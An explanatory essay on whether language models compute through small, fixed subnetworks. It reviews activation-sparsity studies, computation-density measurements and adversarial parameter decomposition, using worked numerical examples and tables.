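Suppose a model has 100 mechanisms of equal size. Each input uses two of them, and every pair is equally common. A researcher who studies a single input can remove the other 98 mechanisms without changing the output. But each mechanism is used by 2% of inputs, so permanently deleting one harms all of those inputs. Deleting 50 leaves only about a quarter of inputs unharmed, because an input is unharmed only if both of its mechanisms remain.

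Now suppose another model uses the same two mechanisms on every input. A test on one input can't distinguish the two models, because 98 mechanisms can be removed from either. A researcher can distinguish them by counting the mechanisms that each model uses on at least one of several inputs. In the model whose mechanisms change, the expected share of mechanisms used at least once over $n$ random inputs is $1 - 0.98^n$.

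| Inputs tested | 1 | 10 | 50 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used by at least one input, changing mechanisms | 2% | 18% | 64% | 98% |
| Used by at least one input, fixed core | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Step 3 of the small-core argument requires something like the fixed core, because pruning deletes the same weights for every input.

### Skipping different parts for each token

In *Deja Vu*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration of input-dependent sparsity in large language models. They ran OPT models with 30 to 175 billion parameters twice on each input, first recording which attention heads and MLP neurons produced the largest outputs, then using only those. They could skip more than 80% of the heads and 95% of the MLP neurons for a given token and still get similar predictions and task scores.

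Liu and colleagues distinguish this from pruning heads because different examples relied on different parts, so a head that one example could skip might be necessary for another. Which parts were needed also depended on the surrounding text. When they chose parts using only each token's initial vector, before any layer had added context, accuracy fell even at 50% sparsity.

Much of the sparsity in the MLPs comes from ReLU, the function OPT models use to compute neuron outputs, which turns every negative number into zero. Skipping a neuron whose output is zero doesn't change the result for that token. In BLOOM, which uses a different function to compute neuron outputs, the researchers skipped only 30% of the MLP neurons, along with half the attention heads.

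In the two-run test, the researchers also used the results of a full first run to decide what to skip. For practical use, they trained small networks to predict which parts each token would need. With these predictions, OPT-175B kept its average accuracy up to about 75% sparsity, compared with about 85% in the two-run test.

In *Polar Sparsity*, Shrestha, Settlemyer and colleagues (2025) found a close counterpart to the model with 100 changing mechanisms. In the early layers of OPT-66B, fewer than 1% of neurons are active on an average token. But across 10,000 samples, almost all early-layer neurons in OPT models were active at least once.

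This result is also relevant to "dead" neurons. Kervadec and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Voita and colleagues that models with ReLU have many dead neurons, especially in early layers. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the quiet neurons in OPT's early layers are not dead. But they count any output above zero, so their count doesn't show that each neuron contributed usefully, and a few may still be dead.

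Inputs also use some parts of the network more often than others. Liu and colleagues found that the number of neurons and heads in use grew more slowly than the number of inputs, and took this as a sign of uneven use. Slower growth alone is weak evidence, because it also occurs in the example where all 100 mechanisms are equally likely to be used. There, 50 inputs use 64 mechanisms, rather than the 100 that proportional growth would give. But Shrestha and colleagues counted how often each head ranked among the most active over 100,000 tokens, and found that some heads did so far more often than others.

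### Sparsity in newer models

Most newer models do not use ReLU, so few of their neurons output exactly zero, and researchers have to decide which small values to ignore. In *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models*, Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues (2024) set small entries to zero in the internal vectors of Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They reached 40% to 50% sparsity with little loss of performance.

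In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) kept the largest values in a vector until they accounted for a chosen share of the total size, and set the rest to zero. If four neurons have outputs of 5, 3, 1 and 1 and the share is 80%, this rule keeps only the 5 and the 3. The researchers then found the highest sparsity, meaning the share of values set to zero, at which a model kept at least 99% of its original accuracy. For the neuron outputs in the MLPs, this was 52% in Llama-3.1-8B. In the Gemma 3 family, it rose from 50% in the one-billion-parameter model to 74% in the 27-billion-parameter one. Larger models generally tolerated more sparsity, with exceptions, and the limit varied between tasks.

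An average can hide losses here too. Shrestha and colleagues ran LLaMA-2-7B with only half the attention heads active in every layer after the first, choosing the heads separately for each token. Average accuracy on nine tasks fell from 60.8% to 59.4%, but accuracy on MMLU fell from 41.8% to 35.6%, so the unselected heads still mattered.

Some developers build this kind of sparsity into their models. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many separate MLPs, called experts, and sends each token to only a few. For each token, Qwen3-30B-A3B uses eight of the 128 experts in each layer, and about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters. Keeping only the eight experts chosen for one token would delete experts that the model uses for other tokens.

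### The computation-density study

In January 2026, Kervadec and colleagues tried to measure how much of a model's computation each prediction requires. They tested 13 models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters on 5,000 fragments of Wikipedia text, averaging 20 words each. They treated each run of a model as a graph. Its nodes are the vectors at each layer and token position, and its connections are the contributions that add up to each vector. A contribution can be what an attention head moves from one token to another, what an MLP adds at one position, or the existing vector carried forward in the residual stream.

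They reduced the graph as follows:

1. Run the full model and score each connection by adding up the absolute values in the vector it carries.
2. Start from the final vector, which determines the prediction, and work backward. Keep a connection if its score reaches a threshold and it feeds into a node already in the subgraph.
3. Set the other connections to zero, run the model again and measure the total variation distance between the new prediction and the original.
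4. Repeat with 15 thresholds, to get subgraphs ranging from a few connections to nearly the whole graph.

The computation density $\rho$ is the area under the curve of error against size:

$$\rho = \int_0^1 \epsilon(s)\,ds$$

where $s$ is the share of connections kept and $\epsilon(s)$ is the error at that size. Suppose the error is 1 with no connections, 0.5 with half of them and 0 with all of them. Joining these points with straight lines gives a density of 0.5. If the error with half the connections were only 0.1, the density would be 0.3. A low density means that a small subgraph comes close to the full model's prediction.

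The error fell roughly linearly as the subgraphs grew, with no sharp threshold at which a small core began to work. Densities clustered around the middle of the scale but varied widely between inputs. For OLMo2-7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, a passage about a music review had a density of 0.5, and one about the history of mathematics in economics had a density of 0.8. Kervadec and colleagues concluded that language models generally compute densely and that circuit researchers should not assume sparsity.

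### The top token and the rest of the prediction

At one threshold, the subgraphs of OLMo2-7B contained 30% of the connections on average. They reproduced at most the top 20% of the full model's probability, which is enough to recover the most likely token but not the whole distribution.

| | Token A | Token B | Token C | Token D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Subgraph | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

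Token A is the most likely token in both predictions, so a program that always picks the most likely token would write the same word. But the total variation distance between the predictions is 0.18, and a program that samples from the probabilities would choose token D more than twice as often with the subgraph. A test that checks only the top token would not detect this change.

Kervadec and colleagues found that aggressive pruning often preserves the top token but flattens the rest of the distribution. They warn that text generated from such a distribution can become repetitive. This may be one reason pruned reasoning models repeat themselves, though they did not test those models.

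### Inputs that need more computation

Texts with high density in one model tended to have high density in others. The average rank correlation between pairs of models was 0.48, which suggests that density depends partly on the text. Since the researchers measured every model the same way, a quirk of the method could also have contributed to the agreement.

To find out which texts need more computation, Kervadec and colleagues had five models continue 660 prompts and measured the density for each word the models generated. Density was higher for rarer words in all five models. In three, it also tended to fall as the context grew longer. The trend was flatter in the other two.

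*Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern using a different measure. In models trained to keep most neurons inactive, more neurons were active on informative words, such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde", and at positions with little earlier context. If rare words need additional parts of the network, pruning could delete those parts with little effect on the average loss, though neither study tested this directly.

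### A better search finds smaller subgraphs

One weakness in the January study could make computation look denser than it is. Setting connections to zero can give later layers vectors unlike any they received in training, so some of the error may come from this disruption rather than from missing information.

Ranking connections by size can also pick the wrong ones. Suppose three connections contribute 10, −10 and 1, so their sum is 1. Keeping only the largest in absolute value gives either 10 or −10, and keeping the two largest gives 0. Choosing by size therefore gives the correct sum only when all three are kept, although the smallest connection alone would give it.

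Kervadec and colleagues acknowledged that a better selection method might find smaller subgraphs, and in May 2026 Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues published such a method in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*. The method scores each connection by its share of the total size of all the connections entering the same node. It then repeatedly adds the highest-scoring connection available until the subgraph reaches a set size.

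| | January 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 13, with 0.5–13 billion parameters | 10, with 7–14 billion parameters |
| Average text length | 20 words | 40 words |
| Subgraph that recovers the top token | about 30% of connections (OLMo2-7B) | about 0.1% of connections |
| How error falls | roughly in a straight line | steeply up to about 1% of connections, then slowly |

The new subgraphs reproduced the top 40% to 60% of the probability with about 1% of the connections. Matching more of the distribution required far larger subgraphs. The researchers now describe the computation as a sparse core that makes a rough prediction, followed by denser computation that refines it.

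This reverses the earlier conclusion that computation is dense throughout. The longer texts explain only a little of the change. The number of attention connections grows roughly with the square of the text's length, so doubling the length could reduce the required share by a factor of about four, far less than the observed factor of 300. Most of the January estimate therefore seems to reflect how the researchers chose connections. The May study still keeps the largest connections and sets the rest to zero, so even smaller subgraphs may exist.

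Density still varied with the input after the method changed. The correlation between models averaged 0.52 in the May study, and predicting common words still took less computation than predicting rare ones.

### Connections and weights

The 0.1% figure is a share of connections, so it does not mean that a model can work with 0.1% of its weights. For a 100-token text, a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer has about five million connections, more than 99% of them in attention. Each MLP connection uses all the weights of its MLP, so a subgraph with just one MLP connection per layer would use every MLP weight in the model, even though those 32 connections would make up less than 0.001% of the graph. In the May study, about 20% of the connections in the small core were MLP connections.

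Pruning and computation density figures therefore measure different things. Pruning 90% of a model's weights removes them at every position in every text. A subgraph for one prediction can leave out 99.9% of the connections and still use most of the model's weights.

### What changes between inputs and what stays

Kervadec and colleagues also checked whether different inputs share a core. They compared the components (heads, MLPs and residual connections) in the 0.1% subgraphs for random pairs of inputs. About half of the components used by either input were used by both. If the two subgraphs are the same size, each shares about two-thirds of its components with the other, far more than expected by chance.

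The overlap is evidence for a partly fixed core, but it may overstate how much computation is shared. Residual and MLP connections make up about half of the small core, and each layer has only a few of these to choose from. Two inputs can also use the same head to move different information. The researchers found that the smallest subgraphs mostly capture shallow statistics, such as how common a word is. Chang and Bergen's small subnetworks similarly captured which words tend to follow one another.

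Real models therefore differ from both examples at the start. They share more parts across inputs than the model with 100 mechanisms used equally often, which would fail on three-quarters of inputs after losing half its mechanisms. But unlike the model with a fixed core, they also use different additional parts on different inputs.

If a model uses some mechanisms much more often than others, it can appear to rely on a fixed core even though the mechanisms it uses change from input to input. Suppose a model has 100 mechanisms and each input uses two. If 98% of inputs use pairs from the same group of 20, and the other 2% use pairs from the remaining 80, then deleting those 80 removes 80% of the model but harms only 2% of inputs. The average loss may rise only slightly, although each deleted mechanism was necessary for some input. Step 3 would then be true for most inputs but false for the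 model as a whole.

Even on a single input, the omitted parts may have duplicated what the remaining parts do. But input-dependent sparsity can still reduce the work of interpretability researchers, because they can explain one prediction without studying the whole network. Parameter decomposition relies on the same idea. However, an explanation of one prediction may not apply to other inputs. In the example with 100 mechanisms that are used equally often, explaining one prediction takes two mechanisms, while explaining 200 predictions takes nearly all of them.

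## Whether a sufficient subnetwork is a full account

Even for a single prediction, a subnetwork can give the right output and still leave out parts that affect it. Suppose a model's logit for one token is 2 higher than its logit for another, and one part of the model adds 3 to this lead while another subtracts 3. If pruning removes both parts and the other contributions stay the same, the lead is still 2.

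| Parts removed | Lead |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| The part that adds 3 | −1 |
| The part that subtracts 3 | 5 |
| Both | 2 |

Removing only the part that adds 3 reverses the model's choice, but removing both parts together produces no change. A researcher who only removed them together might wrongly conclude that neither matters. The loss of a pruned model has the same limitation, because it measures only the combined effect of all the deletions.

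The omission matters when the parts stop cancelling. On another input, the part that subtracts 3 might contribute nothing. The lead would then be 5, but an explanation that left out both parts would predict 2. Further training could also weaken only one of the parts.

Removing one of two copies has no effect, but removing both does damage. The reverse is true of two parts that cancel each other out. A search that trains all its switches together will usually keep one copy, but it can drop both parts of a cancelling pair without doing damage. Language models contain parts that oppose each other, such as the suppression heads involved in self-repair.

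### Removing parts in any combination

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* proposes a stricter test. A researcher lists the parts that the model needs for a given input. Removing the other parts in any combination, wholly or partly, should then leave the output unchanged. The part that adds 3 and the part that subtracts 3 can't both count as unneeded, because removing only one changes the lead.

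The test is less useful for detecting redundancy. For the two copies in $\min(1, a + b)$, a list that includes only $a$ passes, because the output stays at 1 whether $b$ is on or off. A list that includes only $b$ passes for the same reason. Passing the test therefore doesn't show that the omitted parts were idle, which step 3 of the small-core argument requires.

Nobody can try every combination in a real network. Just 20 unneeded parts give more than a million, even without partial removals. In practice, anyone running the test has to search for the combinations most likely to cause problems.

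### Adversarial parameter decomposition

Adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD, does this while dividing a model's weights into pieces. Each piece is a rank-one matrix, $u v^\top$, which reads one direction of its input and writes to one direction of its output. If $v = (1, 1)$ and $u = (2, 0)$, the input $(3, 1)$ gives a reading of 4, and the piece writes $(8, 0)$. The input $(1, -1)$ gives a reading of 0, so it writes nothing. A piece can therefore matter on some inputs and not on others, although its weights stay the same.

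The method trains the pieces as follows:

1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces plus a remainder, which training keeps small. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so a piece need not correspond to a single neuron or attention head.
2. Train a second network to estimate each piece's causal importance $g$ at each position in the text. A value of 1 means that the model needs the piece there, and 0 means that it should be possible to remove it.
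3. Multiply each piece by a mask value $m = g + (1 - g)r$, where $r$ can be any number from 0 to 1. A piece with $g = 1$ always stays fully on. If $g = 0$, the mask can take any value from 0 to 1.
4. Choose the values of $r$ at random, run the masked model, and measure the KL divergence between its predictions and the original's.
5. Repeat the run with an adversary, an optimiser that adjusts the values of $r$ to make the predictions as different as possible.
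6. Adjust the pieces and the importance estimates to reduce both errors, with penalties for using many pieces at once and for using the same piece very often.

The penalty on frequent use favors putting unrelated jobs in separate pieces. One piece that the model uses half the time adds more to the penalty than two pieces that it uses a quarter of the time each.

Suppose a model contains 100 pairs of parts, where one part in each pair adds 3 to the output and the other subtracts 3, and the second network wrongly gives all 200 parts an importance of 0. Random masks typically change the output by about 12, because the effects of the removed parts mostly cancel. An adversary that removes only the parts that subtract 3 changes it by 300. Random tests can thus make a bad list of needed parts look much better than it is.

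Based on the dimensions given in the paper, the second network's transformer layers have about 400 million weights, roughly six times as many as the whole model that the researchers decomposed.

### Pieces in a small language model

That model has four layers and 67 million parameters. The researchers decomposed the 28 million weights outside its embedding matrices. They allowed for 38,912 pieces, of which 9,972 stayed in use. The model needed an average of 205 of these, or 2.1%, at each position.

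| What is switched on | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 |
| All pieces, without the remainder | 2.72 |
| Pieces at random strengths allowed by their importance | 2.84 |
| Only the needed pieces | 2.94 |

With only the needed pieces on, the typical probability of the correct token falls from 6.7% to 5.3%. The original model had reached the same loss after about 12% of its training. Random masks, which leave the other pieces partly on, give a lower loss than removing those pieces altogether. The other pieces must therefore contribute to the predictions, even if each adds little.

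The 2.1% figure describes one position in one text, so it isn't the size of a fixed core. Each piece consists of 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, depending on its matrix. The 205 pieces at one position therefore contain 1% to 3% as many numbers as the original matrices that were decomposed. All 9,972 pieces contain 15 to 38 million numbers, roughly as many as those matrices.

### Six pieces or 150

To study one prediction, the researchers kept the pieces fixed and searched for the few that mattered to it. In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". They found six pieces that gave "her" a high probability with the others removed. When they also required the prediction to hold under random and adversarial masks, they found 150.

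| Pieces kept | Probability of "her" with the others off | With random masks | With adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six pieces form two paths:

- Four pieces carry information about gender. Two in the first MLP respond to "princess", and two in the last attention layer move the information to the position of "lost".
- Two pieces in the third MLP respond to "lost" as a verb and make a pronoun such as "her" more likely.

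On their own, these six pieces predict "her" more strongly than the full model does, but the full model's prediction also depends on the other pieces. When the adversary left all six on and changed only the others, the odds of "her" fell to less than 1/2,800 of their value in the full model.

Other pieces promote different words, and in the full model further pieces suppress their effect. When only the six are switched on, the pieces that promote other words are off, so no suppression is needed. An adversary can switch those pieces on and leave off the ones that suppress them. Many of the 144 extra pieces in the larger set probably help with this suppression, although the researchers did not work out what each one does.

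Random masks did not reveal the problem and raised the probability of "her" to 0.969. A search with random masks but no adversary found 14 pieces, but an adversary again reduced the probability to below 0.0005.

The 150 pieces are not a complete account either. Their adversarial score is below the full model's 0.586, and the adversary had only four steps to adjust the masks. With the other pieces off, the 150 give "her" a probability of 1.000, which is further from the full model than the six pieces' 0.895. The search rewarded a high probability for the right word, so it did not push the pieces to reproduce the model's uncertainty.

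The search that found six pieces penalised each extra piece about 11 times as heavily as the one that found 150, which may explain part of the difference in size. A second example, where the penalties differed only by a factor of two, makes this less of a concern. After the text "< u , v", the model gives a closing angle bracket a probability of 0.547, and the two searches found 14 and 158 pieces.

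The bracket example also provides the best evidence that the adversary detects something real. When the researchers deleted the 158-piece set's output pieces in the second attention layer at the position of "v", the result depended on the rest of the model:

| Where the researchers deleted the pieces | Probability of the closing bracket |
|---|---|
| Full model | 0.015 |
| 158-piece set, with the others off | about 1.000 |
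| 158-piece set, with adversarial masks | 0.021 |

The full model's prediction depends heavily on these pieces, but when the pieces outside the set are simply switched off, they appear irrelevant. Only the adversarial test gives the same answer as the full model.

### The warning about earlier circuits

The researchers think the same problem probably affects any search that uses masks without an adversary. In a summary of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, they say the problem casts some doubt on the subnetworks found by most other methods. These methods would include searches that try only random replacements and those that simply try to remove as many parts as possible.

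The warning is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from a few prompts in one small model. Earlier searches usually fit one mask to many prompts, which makes the mask less likely to work by accident. Some also replace a deleted signal with its average or with a signal from altered text, so the pathways that favour other words stay partly active. Gao and colleagues, working with models trained to be sparse, used their explanation of a circuit to predict mistakes in the unpruned model, which gives evidence that doesn't depend on the mask alone.

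However, these safeguards don't test every combination. A circuit can reproduce the behaviour on thousands of prompts with everything else off and still omit parts whose effects cancel on all of them. An adversarial test of a published circuit would leave the circuit on and look for a combination of the remaining heads and MLPs that destroys the behaviour. If a mild adversary could find one that works on many prompts at once, the circuit would be sufficient but seriously incomplete.

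### A lookup table that passes the weaker test

The any-combination test also rules out accounts that memorise answers. For example, a decomposition could have one piece for every text in a dataset. Each piece would reproduce the model's output on its own text, and the decomposition would mark it as unneeded on every other text. One last piece, unneeded on every text, would make the pieces add up to the original weights.

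Each text would then need just one piece, which would reproduce the output perfectly. But the collection would be a lookup table. Someone could build it from the model's outputs without examining how the model computes them, and it would predict nothing about new texts.

A network with a single weight shows how the stricter test rules this out. Suppose the network multiplies its input by 2, and the dataset contains the inputs 1 and 3. A lookup-table decomposition could use these pieces:

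| Piece | Weight | Needed for |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | input 1 |
| B | 2 | input 3 |
| Last piece | −2 | neither |

The weights add up to 2, as they should. On input 1, piece A gives the correct output of 2 with the others off. B and the last piece are both supposed to be unneeded on input 1, so switching B on should make no difference, but it raises the output to 4. The decomposition fails because it splits one general rule into a separate copy for each input and adds a piece to cancel the surplus.

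Passing the test would also let researchers explain a few predictions at a time and combine the results into an account of a whole behaviour. Suppose one text needs the pieces in $S_1$ and another needs those in $S_2$. If the unneeded pieces can be removed in any combination, the model with both sets on gives nearly the right output on both texts. In the lookup table, combining A and B gives a weight of 4, which is wrong for both inputs.

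A less extreme version of the problem can occur in practice. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) used an earlier method to decompose GPT-2 small on two sentences, about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and Tiger Woods playing golf. They warn that when a decomposition needs so little of the model, training can create new computation in the unused pieces, and the result may be a smaller circuit that doesn't show how the original works. To make this less likely, they also trained the decomposition with only some layers replaced at a time, so that pieces in one layer couldn't rely on new computation in another.

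Christensen and Smith found 96 active pieces and checked some of them in the original model. Suppressing the directions of two pieces active on parts of Kobe Bryant's name greatly reduced the probability of "basketball", and suppressing one active on "Woods" did the same for "golf". Each change had little effect on the other athlete. With the "Woods" direction suppressed, the model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for golf's most famous athlete, so the change affected the link from athlete to sport but not the link back. These results are better evidence about the original model than the small number of pieces is, because they come from changing that model directly.

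### How far the decomposition passes its own test

VPD only partly passes the any-combination test. The researchers gave a fresh adversary increasing numbers of steps to find harmful masks and measured how far the predictions moved from the original model's.

| Adversarial steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

Assigning equal probability to each of the model's 50,277 tokens would give predictions at most 10.8 from the original's. By 160 steps, the masked model's predictions are much further away than that, although the adversary has changed only pieces that the method classifies as unneeded or partly needed. Even 20 steps do substantial damage. Therefore, either the method's list of needed pieces is incomplete by its own standard, or that standard is too strict.

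Some of the strictness comes from harmless noise. Suppose 1,000 unused pieces each raise or lower a logit by 0.01, at random. Together they typically shift it by about 0.3, but an adversary that removes the roughly 500 that lower it leaves a shift of about 5, which is enough to change the prediction. Under the stricter test, all 1,000 pieces would then count as needed, and an account that lists only ten useful pieces would fail, although the model gains nothing from the other 1,000.

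To limit this problem, the researchers make the adversary use the same masks for a whole batch of texts. Noise that raises a logit on one text will often lower it on another, so the adversary has to find flaws that affect many texts. This makes the collapse at 160 steps harder to attribute to chance. The researchers think a better decomposition could be much more robust.

They have no general answer to how much robustness is enough, but they suggest considering which combinations of pieces someone might actually remove. An engineer who wants a model to forget biology, for example, could remove the pieces that matter only in biology texts. The model should then behave normally on everything else. A failure that occurs only after removing an exact combination of 5,000 unrelated pieces would matter much less for this purpose.

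The pieces also depend partly on the random starting point. The researchers ran the decomposition more than once, matched each piece with the most similar one from another run, and measured their cosine similarity, which is 1 for pieces that point in the same direction. The average was 0.28, compared with 0.01 before training. The directions that the pieces read and write were more similar, at about 0.5. Pieces from different runs are therefore far more similar than chance would predict, but they are not the same set. The researchers suggest that many different decompositions may be equally faithful, in which case even a perfect test would not identify one correct list.

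Mechanisms that are always active pose another difficulty, because the method separates pieces by finding inputs that need one and not another. In an online discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a commenter pointed out that the circuits most worth understanding, such as those behind deception, might be active on many tokens. One of the researchers replied that the method can find a circuit that is always active but would struggle to separate several such circuits in the same layer.

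### Later tests of the method

The first results come from a very small model, and a later comparison raises doubts about larger ones. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) applied VPD to one weight matrix in each of three models and compared it with the paper's own method, ASPD. ASPD links each piece to a pattern in the model's internal vectors and trains it to reproduce the output of its own matrix, whereas VPD trains its pieces to reproduce the whole model's predictions.

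To test whether the pieces were interpretable, Cao and colleagues showed a language model four examples on which one piece was active and a fifth on which a different piece was active. The language model had to pick the odd one out, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

| | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPD | 37% | 20% | 22% |
| ASPD | 68% | 62% | 57% |

In the two larger models, the VPD pieces could be told apart no better than chance. Cao and colleagues also tried to alter one internal feature of a model by deleting the pieces that affected it most. With VPD, this was no more precise than deleting random pieces.

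These results come from the developers of a competing method, and other settings might have suited VPD better. They also measure something different from the any-combination test. A piece can be active on a clear category of text and still belong to an account that omits half the computation. Cao and colleagues left VPD's ablation training out of their method after finding that its effects on their scores were mixed or harmful. Their pieces are easier to recognise, but that doesn't show that the pieces marked as inactive can be removed in any combination.

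A more favourable result comes from the original 67-million-parameter model. In *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a researcher at Goodfire, the company where much of the work on VPD took place, tried to destroy the model's ability to predict German. The researcher chose one piece whose label mentioned only German and trained a single number, the strength of that piece. Training on about four tokens of German text reversed the number's sign. The model then predicted German no better than chance, while its loss on English rose by less than 0.1.

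LoRA, a common method that trains small additions to the weights, needed 32 German tokens to do as well. This comparison favours the single piece, because the decomposition and its labels had already drawn on German text. The effects on other languages are more informative. The training penalised damage only to English, and LoRA badly damaged French, Spanish and Italian. Changing the single piece damaged Italian but mostly spared French and Spanish. Further checks showed that the piece was not purely German, although its label had suggested it was, but the label had still predicted most of the edit's effects.

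### What the six pieces explain

The six pieces in the princess example are also useful, though they are not a full account. They closely match the strongest contributors in the two main paths of the 150-piece set. Deleting one of them from the full model, the piece that carries gender information out of the last attention layer, changes the top prediction from "her" to "his", so that piece's role is not just an artifact of the search.

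The six pieces still predict "her" when "lady" replaces "princess". A similar search on "The prince lost his crown" found another set of six, which predicts "his". This second set also predicts "his" for the princess sentence. Its pieces that carry gender respond to both men and women, though more often to men, so the model may predict "his" unless something indicates a woman.

This is a good partial explanation of why the model chooses "her" rather than "his". It is also short enough for a person to follow, unlike the 150-piece set, and it gives a researcher who wants to change the pronoun a place to start.

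The six pieces don't explain why the full model gives "her" a probability of only 0.586, which words compete with it, or what keeps their probabilities down. Step 4 of the small-core argument fails for these questions because the answers depend on parts that the small account leaves out. The omission matters most when someone plans to change the model. An edit that weakened the pieces suppressing the competing words could make the model stop predicting "her", and a researcher who had studied only the six pieces would have no reason to expect it.
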